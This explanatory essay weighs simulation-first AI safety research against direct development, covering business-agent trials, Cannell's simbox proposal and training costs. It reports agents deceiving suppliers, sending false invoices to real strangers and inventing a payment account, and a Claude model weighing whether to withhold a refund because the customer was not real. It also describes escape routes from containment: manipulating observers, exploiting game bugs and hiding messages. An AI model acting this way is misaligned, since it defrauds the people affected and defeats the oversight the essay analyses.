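# Does simulation-based AI safety research fall behind direct development, and what does competition do to it?

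## What does it mean to develop AI in simulation first?

In simulation-first development, developers train and test AI systems inside simulated worlds and bring a design into the real world only after it has passed. The usual practice is direct development, in which developers train a system on real-world data, connect it early to real tools and users, and test and repair it as they go. Some researchers who fear that advanced AI could do serious harm prefer the simulated route because a system that misbehaves inside a simulation hurts nobody outside it. The standing objection is that this route is slow. If a careful developer finishes two years after a careless one, people will live with the careless developer's system for those two years.

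### One shop, two teams

Two companies might each want an agent to run a small online shop. An agent here is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser and a bank account, without a person approving each step.

The first company builds a simulated economy in which programs play the customers, the suppliers and the bank. It develops several hundred versions of its agent there, each with a slightly different design or training, lets each one run a shop for a simulated year, and reads the records. One version pays its suppliers late. Another has learned to raise profits by promising refunds and never sending them. The company drops both, varies the designs that behaved well, and repeats the process. It lets real customers use the agent only after a version has passed these tests.

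The second company has one version of its agent. In the first week, it gives the agent a real bank account and inbox, and staff watch what happens. When the agent sells stock below cost, an engineer adds a pricing tool. When it spams strangers, an employee apologises and blocks its outgoing mail.

A company that develops its AI in simulation can replay the same bad day a thousand times without harming anyone, but its findings are only as good as its simulated customers. One that works with real customers meets kinds of people no programmer would have thought to simulate, though it sees each failure only once, after it has affected someone.

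Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has a test called *Vending-Bench 2* in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models six times each, then ran four more games in which they competed with one another. According to *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Because the suppliers were also simulated, nobody lost anything.

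Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that affected real people. The startup gave each of seven models $300 and an unlocked computer, and told it to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the email accounts.

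Andon Labs also ran a trial with real accounts, and it built in some of the fixes beforehand. In this trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models started five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and the rules forbade cold outreach and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen businesses lost money.

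These trials match only the testing half of the story. The models were trained on huge amounts of real-world text, not in a toy economy, before anyone tested them with a simulated vending machine. In this report's terms, their makers are direct developers who also use simulations.

### Most laboratories do some of both

The two companies are at opposite ends of a range, and pure cases of either are hard to find. Even the first simulated vending machine, in *Vending-Bench* (2025), was connected to the outside. A second AI agent took the place of the worker who restocks the machine, but the main agent looked up products through a working search engine. It was therefore a simulation but not quite a sandbox, which is a computing environment cut off from outside systems so that nothing running in it can affect them.

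The next step was partly simulated. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* presents this as the logical follow-up to the simulated business. The fridge, the money and the customers were real, but the email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model. The faults appeared in use, as they would for the second company. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told people to send payments to an account it had invented. Andon Labs then gave it better tools.

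Developers also use real-world experience to design simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists what the newer version of the test adds: hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs has since simulated a real incident, as its co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) explained in his talk *Vending-Bench*. By then the company had AI agents running a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. At one station, a listener asked Google's Gemini for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. One incident did not show how often this would happen, and no one can run hundreds of identical radio stations to find out. So the team copied the station, with its real history, into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times for each of four models. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the song in about half of its trials,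 Grok 4.3 in more than nine out of ten, and the other two models never did.

I don't think this case supports treating the two approaches as rivals, because the real station produced a situation nobody had scripted and the copy provided the frequency.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal is older than any of these systems, and its first versions were far more ambitious. The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) summarises a talk from that year in which the philosopher David Chalmers considered several ways machines might come to exceed human intelligence and judged simulated evolution the most likely. He suggested running it in a virtual environment that humans create and monitor, and argued that this was also the safest route. His rule for it was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets a character wake up outside the simulated world.

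When Chalmers set out the argument at length in 2010, he withdrew much of it. A perfectly sealed simulated world would be useless because its makers could not observe it. Observing it lets information out, and the observers are also able to release the system. A system far more intelligent than they are, with some grasp of human psychology, could work out what to say or do to make them release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to keep information about humans out of the simulation, but he still concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly manage it. He continued to recommend starting early systems in a virtual world, which is safer than starting with a robot body and should give people time to observe a system before it can affect our world. He also noted that constraints on the design of AI might slow the work down, and that commercial or military competition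 might lead developers to ignore them.

Also in 2010, Jacob Cannell posted *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. He proposed raising a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they would believe they were human. Their operators could pause and rewind that universe and listen to any inhabitant's inner monologue. The inhabitants would not try to escape because they would not believe there was an outside world.

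Readers were unimpressed, and one asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant, manipulative adult in the same way. Cannell replied that containing a mind that knows about its captors is a different problem from containing one that has no idea it is in a box. That is fair, but it means containment depends entirely on the AI's ignorance. Another commenter argued that whatever the AIs invented would fit their world and might fail in ours, so humans would have to test and rework all of it, wasting the time saved by running the minds at high speed.

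By 2016 the discussion had moved from philosophy to engineering. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) starts from the premise that testing a capable system may itself be dangerous. It imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with something like the full range of human abilities, whose only goal is a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. An AGI could do the same, set the score to the largest number the field can hold, and then look for a flaw in the program that runs the game, in case escaping it would allow a higher score. After these two exploits, it would be running on an ordinary server, perhaps with internet access, and could try to raise the scores in many other games of Mario. It could do all this without having been given a hostile goal.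 Because testing is the main way to find out how intelligent a system is and what it wants, developers cannot know beforehand whether a given test is safe to run.

Babcock and colleagues listed requirements for a container for such tests, including blocking unintended channels, keeping the system from tampering with the logs, and restoring the hardware to a clean state afterwards. They also sorted containment by its burden on the developer. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably hampers the work, and heavy containment severely hinders it. The methods with the best theoretical guarantees were heavy, and they judged these too burdensome for a project with competitors. They thought researchers at the time were unlikely to adopt, or need, anything beyond light containment. This shifted the argument from Chalmers's question of whether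 a perfect box is possible to how much containment a developer in a hurry will accept.

### How a simbox works

Twelve years later, Cannell (2022) presented a much fuller design of his idea in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. He coined "simbox" for a sandboxed simulation whose inhabitants do not know they are in a simulation. He expected AGI to come from deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, and to resemble the human brain. He aimed to find designs for minds that learn what others want and come to care about it.

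A simbox project begins by building a world that contains no modern knowledge. It might be an ancient village, or a fantasy kingdom where magic replaces technology so that agents still have something difficult to master and something dangerous to gain. The simplest version could be a text adventure run by a language model. Agents grow up in this world with no words for computers or simulations. This is meant to keep them harmless, since Cannell thinks a mind's abilities depend heavily on what it has had the chance to learn. Einstein, raised in a village around 400 BCE, would most likely have become a farmer. It is also meant to keep the test reliable, because an agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever its real values are. Belief in a god who rewards kindness after death would spoil the test in the same way, so Cannell wanted worlds without divine judgement,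 or with gods who judge people on something irrelevant.

Human observers outside the simulation can search an agent's past and present thoughts, and panels of them score how far it acts for the good of others. Information generally flows only outward, so the agents never see the scores and can't learn from them how to please the judges. But the scores still decide which designs the project keeps, and over many rounds that could favour designs whose agents only appear kind. Inspecting the agents' thoughts should catch this, but Cannell conceded that inspecting every important decision so closely may cost too much.

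The most promising designs go on to a final test, in which one agent wins enough power to decide the fate of its world. It can either sacrifice its own life to revive all the other agents and permanently empower them, or leave them dead and rule forever. As a check on the judges, the project can then show the losing agents several finished worlds and ask which one they would choose to live in.

Developers usually take only the design out of the simbox, leave the individual agents behind, and train the winning design again on real knowledge. This partly answers the commenter of 2010, because nobody needs the agents' inventions to work in the real world. But it depends on a different assumption, that a design which produced a generous wizard will also produce a generous system when trained on internet text. Cannell hoped that many runs at different scales would make this predictable.

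Today's language models are a poor fit for the scheme. They are trained on internet text before any test begins, so they already have the concept of a simulation. In one of Petersson's simulated businesses, a Claude model's reasoning included the option of withholding a refund because the customer was not real.

### Three ways to fall behind

People who say that simulation-first research lags can mean at least three different things.

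Build delay is the extra time a simulation-first project needs to produce a system as capable as its rivals'. Cannell estimated that if a direct developer needs N training runs to reach AGI, a simbox project would ideally need N+1. The additional run, which takes place outside the simbox, is the build delay. How much extra training a simbox project would need is disputed, and his estimate is at the optimistic end.

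Another is release delay, the time a developer holds back a finished system to test it. If the shop agent is ready in March and the company runs it through simulated years until June, while a competitor opens for business, the release delay is three months.

The third is outdated evidence, meaning safety findings about systems that have been replaced by the time the findings arrive. Anthropic's account of the office shop concerns Claude Sonnet 3.7, so anyone who reads it in December 2026 to learn how Claude treats customers is reading about a model several generations old. Tests also become outdated. According to Petersson, AI agents at first struggled to run vending machines, but within about a year and a half the task was too easy to be worth testing.

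A project can have one of these problems without the others. An outside evaluator such as Andon Labs need not delay anyone's release, but its results still go out of date. A company with excellent simulators might build a system as fast as anyone else, then wait six months to release it. Competition also affects each problem differently. Release delay is a choice, so managers worried about a rival's announcement can quickly reverse it. Build delay results from decisions made years earlier, which no one can quickly undo. Evidence can go out of date faster even when testers work at the same speed as before, because everyone else has sped up.

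## How much extra time and money does simulation cost?

Cannell gives his estimate of N+1 training runs in a footnote to *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* and defends it at greater length in the discussion underneath. A training run takes an untrained network all the way to a usable model. No project is likely to get AGI right on the first attempt, so N is the number of runs its developers will go through as they learn and change the design.

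Cannell argued that developers who already train their agents in artificial environments, such as video games, could do all N runs in a simbox for nearly the same money. Boxed and unboxed agents have the same design and need the same amount of computing; only the environment differs. The one added expense is a final run on real knowledge, which raises the total cost by 2% if N is 50. Cannell thought the increase could be smaller if the last system reused some of what the earlier ones had learned.

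This works only if simulating the world takes little computing, and Cannell thought it would. Game developers save computing by simulating only what a player can see, and a simbox could do the same, so a mountain range nobody visits would take almost none. The main expense would then be the minds, which the project would have had to pay for anyway. He also assumed that the last run would succeed. If the design behaves badly once it has read the internet, the developers have to go back to the simbox and will need at least N+2 runs.

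### The price of one more run

Cannell estimated that that last run would cost less than $10 million. By his estimate, a network matching the human brain would do about 10^16 operations (additions and multiplications) a second and need about 30 years of experience, or 10^9 seconds, for a total of 10^25 operations. The best graphics processors of 2022, the chips used to train neural networks, could do about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need 10^10 seconds, or about 300 years.

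Cannell's estimate is right if the chips always run at top speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the rent of a chip of about that power at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so 317 years of chip time, or 2.8 million hours, would cost $4 million to $8 million. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training gets only 15% to 35% of their top speed. At that rate, the same run costs $12 million to $56 million. *Data on AI Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, also gives tens of millions of dollars for a run of this size. Cannell's estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of five, but this only slightly weakens his argument.

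The time is more of a worry. He expected an early AGI to need 100 to 1,000 chips. A thousand chips at top speed would finish the run in just under four months, but at 15% to 35% of top speed they would take eleven months to a little over two years. Ten thousand chips at those speeds would take five to eleven weeks. The developers cannot start the run until they have a finished design, so all of that time is build delay.

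Some developers find even a modest delay hard to accept. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than the earlier GPT-4.5. More training would have taken more time, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure.

Developers have also moved well past 10^25 operations. Grok 4's training run, still the largest known to Epoch AI in July 2026, took about 5 × 10^26. It cost $490 million by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly fifty times Cannell's figure. Budgets have grown too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a training run as expensive as Grok 4's would have taken about 5% of that.

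Cannell's argument holds only if the final run is a small part of a project's total spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their own spending on this when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated from the companies' released models that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

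Repeating the final runs would therefore have raised OpenAI's computing bill by about a tenth, as if N were 10, and MiniMax's by more than a fifth, as if N were 4 or 5. These numbers are rough. Without Hailuo, a family of video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The percentage increase in total development cost would be smaller still, because the total includes salaries. Epoch AI found in 2024 that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model. Cannell was right that exploration costs far more than the last run, at least for companies that train on text other people have written.

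### A sealed world has no library

Language models learn quickly because civilisation has already produced the text they train on. A simbox has to keep most of that text out, so its inhabitants would have to create their own culture to learn from. A commenter on Cannell's essay doubted that a simbox project could manage this, and thought the computing needed would be closer to that for simulating a civilisation than for simulating one mind.

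Cannell calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had read the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience, at 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. His figures imply that brain-sized agents would use about 1.6 × 10^27 operations to produce all of that text by talking day and night, or 160 times as many as his final run. This estimate is crude, because much smaller programs could write some of the text, which would lower the total, and real people don't talk day and night, which would raise it.

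Cannell replied that a mind built like a human one would not need so much. He expected AGI to require about 20 years of experience, which a hundred copies of an agent could gather in about ten weeks by pooling what they learned. His example was VPT, an OpenAI system that he said reached expert level at Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of play. The example is awkward because VPT learned mostly from videos that human players had put online, so people had already supplied the ten years of play for free.

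He also said a simbox need not start from nothing. Its developers have to keep out modern knowledge and anything else that doesn't fit the simulated world, but that still leaves them a lot to work with, seemingly including old books. He didn't expect a historical upbringing to be a handicap, because the human brain has hardly changed in several thousand years and intelligence is general. A design that learns well in an ancient village should therefore learn well now.

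No one has trained an AGI in a simulated ancient village, but researchers have trained a language model on only old texts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They compared it with a "modern twin" that had the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation, but learned from web text. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse overall, though the gap roughly halved when the team removed questions that wouldn't have made sense in 1930.

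Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scanning and the subject matter of old books explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, they found that a model trained on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A simbox project could pay to fix the transcription errors.

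Programming was much harder for models trained on the old texts. They had never read about digital computers, so the team showed them examples of Python code before giving them problems to solve. Their few correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. This may not be a problem for Cannell's plan, because he would teach modern skills in the final run, outside the simulation. He needs the simulated world to show which designs learn well, and talkie's results on language and number tasks are mildly encouraging evidence that it could.

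The evidence is less encouraging on keeping modern knowledge out of the model. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. To train it for conversation, they used Claude models to judge its answers and to practise with it. After this training, a smaller version answered in listicles.

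The supply of old books is also limited. By a preliminary estimate, the team could expand its collection to well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Far less text survives from the ancient world that Cannell had in mind. A simbox stocked with the books of 1930 would also contain a great deal of Christianity, including the Last Judgement, which he was anxious to keep from his agents. Going further than the old books allow requires generating new text inside the sealed world.

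The commenter suggested saving money by building one master simulation and training every design on the data it produced. This would also make designs easier to compare, because any difference between two agents would have to come from their designs. But in Cannell's scheme, an agent's character depends heavily on its upbringing. Testing only one upbringing wouldn't show whether a kind design stays kind after a different upbringing. Cannell thought several worlds would be affordable, since games already generate landscapes and characters automatically.

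### The wrong route to AGI

Cannell asked the commenter to set language models aside and consider another route, which he associated with Google's laboratory DeepMind. Researchers on this route study how the brain works and test new designs in increasingly hard games, first Atari and later Minecraft. Their experiments already take place in closed worlds, so running them in a simbox changes very little, and the case for N+1 is good.

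Cannell had technical reasons for preferring it. Nearly all language models use a type of network called a transformer, which is fast to train because it processes a long stretch of text all at once. This design gives it little ability to feed its own thoughts back into itself. Cannell believed that creative work depends on long trains of thought, so he thought transformers were unlikely to reach AGI in the form they had in 2022. He thought a scratchpad, where the model writes notes and rereads them, would probably help, but he expected the result to remain badly constrained.

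This premise has held up least well. Developers did add the scratchpad, by building models that reason at length in writing before they answer, and it helped far more than he expected. People still argue about what counts as AGI, but the agents running small businesses in 2026 were developed from language models. Their developers rely on human text in each of the N runs, so they would have to replace that text every time if they moved the runs into a sealed world. The N+1 estimate applies to a project that starts from game-playing agents, which is not how the leading companies are working.

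Cannell's route could still work. A brain-like design that learned as much from 20 years of experience as a child does would not need the library, and most of the objection about data would disappear. Nobody has such a design yet, so the cheap version of simulation-first development depends on someone inventing one.

### Who lives in the village?

In *Blog post review* (2022), on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey saw a fair amount of promise in simboxes but expected the approach to fail by default, because computing costs would either make it uncompetitive or push developers into releasing AGI without enough testing.

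His biggest concern was the number of inhabitants. A small village is probably enough to expose many types of psychopath, but it won't show how an agent treats outsiders, because everyone in a village is a neighbour. Testing that would take a larger society, and he didn't know how large. He also worried about resources. An agent in a poor world might seem modest only because it had little to gain by being ambitious. If the world looks as rich as ours, the agent may try to build a planet-sized computer in it, and the developers would then have to either shut the simulation down or let the agent discover that something is wrong.

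Cannell answered that the population adds almost no cost, because training is most efficient when a developer runs many copies of an agent in parallel, and those copies can live in the same world as neighbours. Simple game characters can fill out the rest of the population. He would also give the world a physics in which nobody can build a computer, so that it could look as vast as ours without the hardware needed to simulate a world that large. McCluskey remained sceptical about the population, and neither of them estimated its cost.

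Cannell estimated that a cluster of 1,000 chips could run 100 to 1,000 brain-sized agents at human speed or faster, but only if they shared most of their memories, skills and concepts. A village of such similar agents is a poor place to study how an agent treats people unlike itself. He suggested spreading 100 clones over 100 copies of the world, one in each. This looks more natural to the agents, but it leaves fewer brain-sized agents in each world, so the simple characters have to fill more of the roles.

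A reader of McCluskey's review thought computing was the easy part. The test is worth running only if the simulated neighbours are humanlike, and the reader doubted that anyone could make them so without first copying real human minds into computers. Language models have weakened this objection a good deal, since they already play customers and suppliers in simulated businesses, and playing a villager is not obviously harder. But they learned to do this from text on the internet, so a developer who fills an ancient village with them puts modern knowledge back into the simulated world.

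McCluskey had a separate doubt about N. Cannell wants his agents to acquire altruism roughly as children do. McCluskey accepted that people mostly learn it, but they may also depend on inborn nudges that evolution had perhaps half a billion years to find. A project could look for substitutes by trial and error, but the search might take more simboxes than anyone could afford. In that case the simbox project and its rival wouldn't have the same N, because the simbox project has to continue after its system is capable, until it is altruistic too.

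A direct developer who insisted on a kind system would also need more attempts, so simulation accounts for only part of the extra cost. But that developer could sell the earlier versions in the meantime, while the simbox project has nothing to sell until it finishes.

Security can also slow the work down. Developers can imagine many ways an AGI might get out of a simbox, including through messages hidden in the results they study. McCluskey warned that a project that tried to guard against all of them would probably be too slow for its results to matter. Cannell replied that a simbox is meant to test whether agents care about others and need not simulate every threat. He argued that once developers know how to build agents that do care, the particular threats stop mattering. This argument helps little while developers are still testing agents that may not care. For that stage, his essay relied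 on agents being ignorant because they were raised in an ancient village, but agents will become less ignorant as the simulated world becomes more realistic.

### Putting the costs together

A simple formula shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let C be the cost of one full training run. Let e be the overhead of simulation, meaning the computing that the world and its extra inhabitants need, as a fraction of C. Let D be the cost of producing the data that a sealed world cannot borrow from ours. A direct project pays N × C. A simulation-first project pays N × C × (1 + e) for its simulated runs, C for the last run outside, and D for the data. Subtracting the direct project's bill and dividing by it gives the added share:

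added share = e + 1/N + D / (N × C)

Cannell thinks e is close to zero and D is zero, which leaves 1/N. The crowded world McCluskey describes raises e, and the missing library the commenter describes raises D.

If a project has 20 runs, an overhead of 5% and free data, simulation adds 5% for the overhead and 5% for the last run, or 10% in all. If the data instead cost as much as 40 training runs, they add another 200%, for a total of 210%. The table gives other cases. All the inputs are invented for illustration except 160C, which is the cost of the endlessly talking agents worked out above.

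| Cost of the data (D) | Added cost with 20 runs | Added cost with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 6% |
| 10C | 60% | 16% |
| 40C | 210% | 46% |
| 160C | 810% | 166% |

The cost of the data matters most. If the data are free, raising N from 20 to 100 changes the project's cost by four percentage points, which is too little to determine anyone's strategy. If the data cost 40C, the same increase in N lowers the project's cost from more than triple the baseline to about one and a half times the baseline.

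A project with many runs does better in the table because it uses one set of data for all of them. This is the commenter's master simulation, and rival projects could in principle share one. The saving shrinks if each design needs its own upbringing. Twenty worlds at 2C each cost 40C, so a project that builds a new, fairly cheap world for every run spends as much as one that builds a single very expensive world.

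The overhead, e, deserves more attention than it gets in the original exchange. At 5% it hardly matters, but if the test needs neighbours who are separate minds, and running them takes as much computing as training the agent, e rises to 1 and the cost doubles, even before the cost of data. Cannell avoids this only if the neighbours are also learners whose experience goes into the same training run.

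If the simbox project needs ten more simulated runs than its rival, for safety, before it has a design it trusts, the added share rises by about another 53 percentage points in the 20-run case.

When a project can't get more chips, the added cost of simulation becomes a longer build. If computing sets the pace, a project that takes two years directly would take about ten weeks longer in simulation at an added cost of 10%, and more than four years longer at 210%. A richer company could avoid some of that delay by renting more chips and having many simulated agents write at once. This wouldn't speed up every step, because some parts of a culture have to develop before others. Agents can't study a book, for example, until another agent has written it.

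### Trying several paths

The comparison so far assumes each project follows one development path. Trying many designs and keeping the safest takes extra time or hardware, whether or not it is done in simulation. If one path takes six months, four paths take 24 months on the same hardware, or six months with four times as much.

A company that rents its chips by the hour pays about the same either way, since the total computing is equal, but it needs four times as many chips at once. A rival with that many chips could put them all into a single path and have a much larger model after six months.

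This cost should not be attributed to simulation, because a direct developer who built four complete systems would pay just as much. But direct developers mostly avoid building that many, since they can compare ideas on small models and build only the best one at full size. They spend most of their computing on experiments, Epoch AI notes, but the leading laboratories may prefer proven methods for their biggest runs, where a failure costs many times more.

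Cannell can't rely on small models as much, because he wants to see what an agent does after it has won power over its world, and a weak agent never gets that far. He therefore planned to scale each of the most promising designs up to human level, and perhaps a little beyond, before choosing among them, which is expensive for each design.

He could still save a lot by dropping weak candidates early. Suppose all four paths run for a month, the best two continue for two more months, and only one completes the remaining three. That takes 11 months on the original hardware, compared with 24 for four full paths. Cannell proposed something similar for the simulated worlds: closing those from which the developers learned little and copying the useful ones.

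A project that cuts its candidates after a month could throw out the best of them, though, because early results may not predict later ones. Cannell's agents start out selfish, because the pursuit of power over their surroundings drives their early learning, and they are supposed to become altruistic as they mature. He expected their scores to go up and down as this happened, and remarked that very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children.

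Direct developers can also save on exploration by copying. A company behind the leaders can read their papers, study their models and skip the experiments that failed. It can also train on a leading model's answers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, and Denain and Wu think such copying may be why MiniMax could put so much of its computing into final runs. They are cautious about this explanation because Z.ai was also behind the leaders, but the share of its computing that went into final runs was close to OpenAI's.

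A simbox project can't train its agents on Claude's answers, because every answer contains some information about the modern world. Its researchers can still read their rivals' papers. But if they are building a brain-like design while everyone else builds transformers, those papers will describe fewer of the dead ends in their own approach, and they will have to spend time and money discovering the rest.

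## Have projects that built directly arrived first?

In general AI, projects that built directly arrived first. The first systems that could do many kinds of useful work learned from text people had already written, while agents trained in simulated worlds remained good mainly at games. The evidence from self-driving cars is less clear. Waymo, which has by far the most driverless miles, uses simulation heavily, but it also tested on real roads for years before it carried passengers without a driver. It still opened a driverless service before its more hurried rivals.

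### Game worlds and internet text

In 2021 DeepMind published XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which a program changes the terrain, the objects and the rules from one game to the next. One game might require an agent to put a yellow ball beside a purple pyramid, and another to stay out of an opponent's sight. During training, the program selected games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current level. The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps.

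DeepMind then gave the agents games they had never played, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and they coped with many of them. An agent that didn't know what to do would often push objects around until it reached its goal. So the agents had a kind of general ability, but only within XLand, and they couldn't read an email or write code.

A year earlier, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text. Steps and tokens aren't comparable units, but judging by these numbers, the XLand agents probably weren't short of practice. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer quiz questions and write simple code. OpenAI hadn't built a translation game to teach it, but people had been putting translations and quizzes online for decades for their own reasons.

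An agent in a game can learn from a success only after it has stumbled on one, whereas a model trained on text can learn from other people's successes. If a task takes twenty correct moves in a row and each move has ten options, an agent that guesses will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts. Designers get round this by starting with easier tasks, as DeepMind did, but then they need a sequence of tasks that leads to everything the agent should be able to do. It is hard to see how a sequence that starts with tasks about yellow balls would lead to contract law.

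OpenAI had tried the other route itself in 2016, when it released Universe, a platform on which agents learned to use games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on it, said in a 2025 interview that the project came far too early. The agents pressed keys more or less at random, so they almost never earned a reward, and they lacked the knowledge that a language model now brings to the same task.

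Simulation did win where the simulated task and the real one were identical. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed the strongest chess program of the time in less than a day. Unlike an office or a street, chess has a complete set of rules to copy, so AlphaZero had no sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world.

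The comparison is harder to make after 2022, when ChatGPT turned language models into a business and they attracted most of the investment. Game-world research might have gone further with the same budget. But GPT-3 was already more useful than the game-world systems before that money arrived.

Nobody appears to have built a simbox at scale, so this evidence doesn't directly test Cannell's proposal. XLand's agents knew nothing of an outside world, as he would have wanted, but they had no language or society, so nobody could test whether they were kind. His argument that a simbox project needs only one extra training run is still untested.

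### Simulation returns as a training method

By 2025 the leading developers had models that could read, plan and write code, and they wanted agents that could finish long tasks. Text helped less with this, because the web has plenty of finished programs but few records of everything a programmer clicked, tried and abandoned along the way. So developers started building environments in which to train their models.

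A typical practice environment simulates a workplace, with an inbox, a customer database and a calendar. The developer writes a task, such as refunding an order and telling the customer, and a small program that checks the database afterwards for the refund. The model attempts the task many times. Reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, then makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely.

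The Chinese company DeepSeek described doing this at scale in its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2. Its researchers generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks, and this later stage of training used more than a tenth as much computing as the initial training on text. A few months earlier, *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders were discussing spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year.

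Generated worlds came into use around the same time. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a three-dimensional scene that a person or an agent can move through. PYMNTS's *Google World Model AI Accelerates Waymo Robotaxi Expansion* explains that AI agents can learn by exploring these scenes instead of studying a fixed set of data. Google opened a test version to some paying subscribers in January 2026, according to Gizmodo. DeepMind also placed SIMA 2, its game-playing agent from November 2025, in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated.

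DeepMind spent years trying to train general agents in games. Its best game-playing agent, SIMA 2, is built on Google's Gemini, a model trained on internet text. Developers now use simulation to help build capable systems, but they add it after training on text.

Direct developers now pay for simulated worlds too, which slightly narrows the cost gap between them and simulation-first projects. The larger cost of replacing the internet's text hasn't changed.

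The new environments also do little of what Cannell wanted a simbox to do. The grading program usually checks whether the job got done. If it checks only the refund, it will give full marks to a model that altered the database in a way the company would have forbidden.

### Have better AI systems replaced research simulations?

*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, by the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023), gives six reasons not to be confident that large research simulations would be superseded before they arrived. If superintelligent AI came first, people could ask it their questions directly, and investment in simulation might turn out to be pointless. Saad had in mind social simulations, with at least tens of thousands of minds that think a little and interact with one another, rather than an office environment where one agent practises handling refunds.

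His argument about safety testing has held up best. He argued that developers might test advanced AI extensively in simulation before releasing it, which would create pressure to run large simulations along the way. Developers do test AI in simulation, but so far they have mostly used small simulations. A simulated vending machine, for example, needs only some suppliers and customers.

Saad also argued that even a superintelligent system would have too little computing power to work out the future of a society or the climate from basic physics, so it would need simulations as approximations. No one can check this for superintelligence yet, but with existing systems, better AI has produced better simulators. Waymo, for example, now builds its simulated streets with Genie 3.

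Saad's other reasons have held up less well or remain open. He thought the first AGIs might be software copies of human brains or tissue grown in a laboratory, with superintelligence still decades away. He already considered this less plausible than before, and the systems of 2026 are neither. He also thought safety concerns might prevent the creation of superintelligence, but developers have continued to build stronger models. Another possibility he raised was that superintelligence might be confined to narrow fields where exact prediction is possible, but this is hard to reconcile with how broad language models have turned out to be. Finally, he suggested that superintelligence might be so expensive that researchers would prefer cheaper simulations. This remains possible, but many social simulations now run on language models themselves, so the two costs tend to fall together.

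Saad's main conclusion came true quickly. When he wrote, researchers had put 25 agents based on ChatGPT into a simulated town. In late 2024 another team released OASIS, a simulated social network that can hold up to a million language-model agents. This meets his size threshold, though scrolling through posts is a limited form of social interaction.

So research simulations weren't superseded before they arrived. They arrived because direct developers had built language models, which made the inhabitants cheap.

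### How many miles does it take to show that a car is safe?

Self-driving cars allow a more exact comparison because their miles can be counted and regulators collect reports of their crashes. They also show where simulation is faster.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the American research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. The chance of a death in any one mile, F, is therefore 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ.

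A developer who wants 95% confidence has to drive so far that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would cover 21.9 million miles a year (100 × 25 × 24 × 365), so they would need about 12.5 years.

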